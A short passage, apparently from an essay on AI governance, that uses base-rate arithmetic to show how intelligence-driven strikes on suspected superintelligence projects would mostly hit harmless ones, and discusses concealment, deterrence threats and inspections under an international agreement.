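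Even good intelligence would lead to many mistaken attacks if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose one in 100 large projects is close to superintelligence, and spies flag 90 per cent of these dangerous projects but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 9 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones, so a government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

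A rival can also make its projects harder to attack by putting data centres underground or spreading a training run across several sites. The same measures would hide the work from foreign intelligence and make mistakes more likely. Miotti and MIRI would both keep threats in reserve, to enforce an agreement or deter states outside it. Under an agreement, inspectors could visit a suspicious data centre before any state decided to bomb it.
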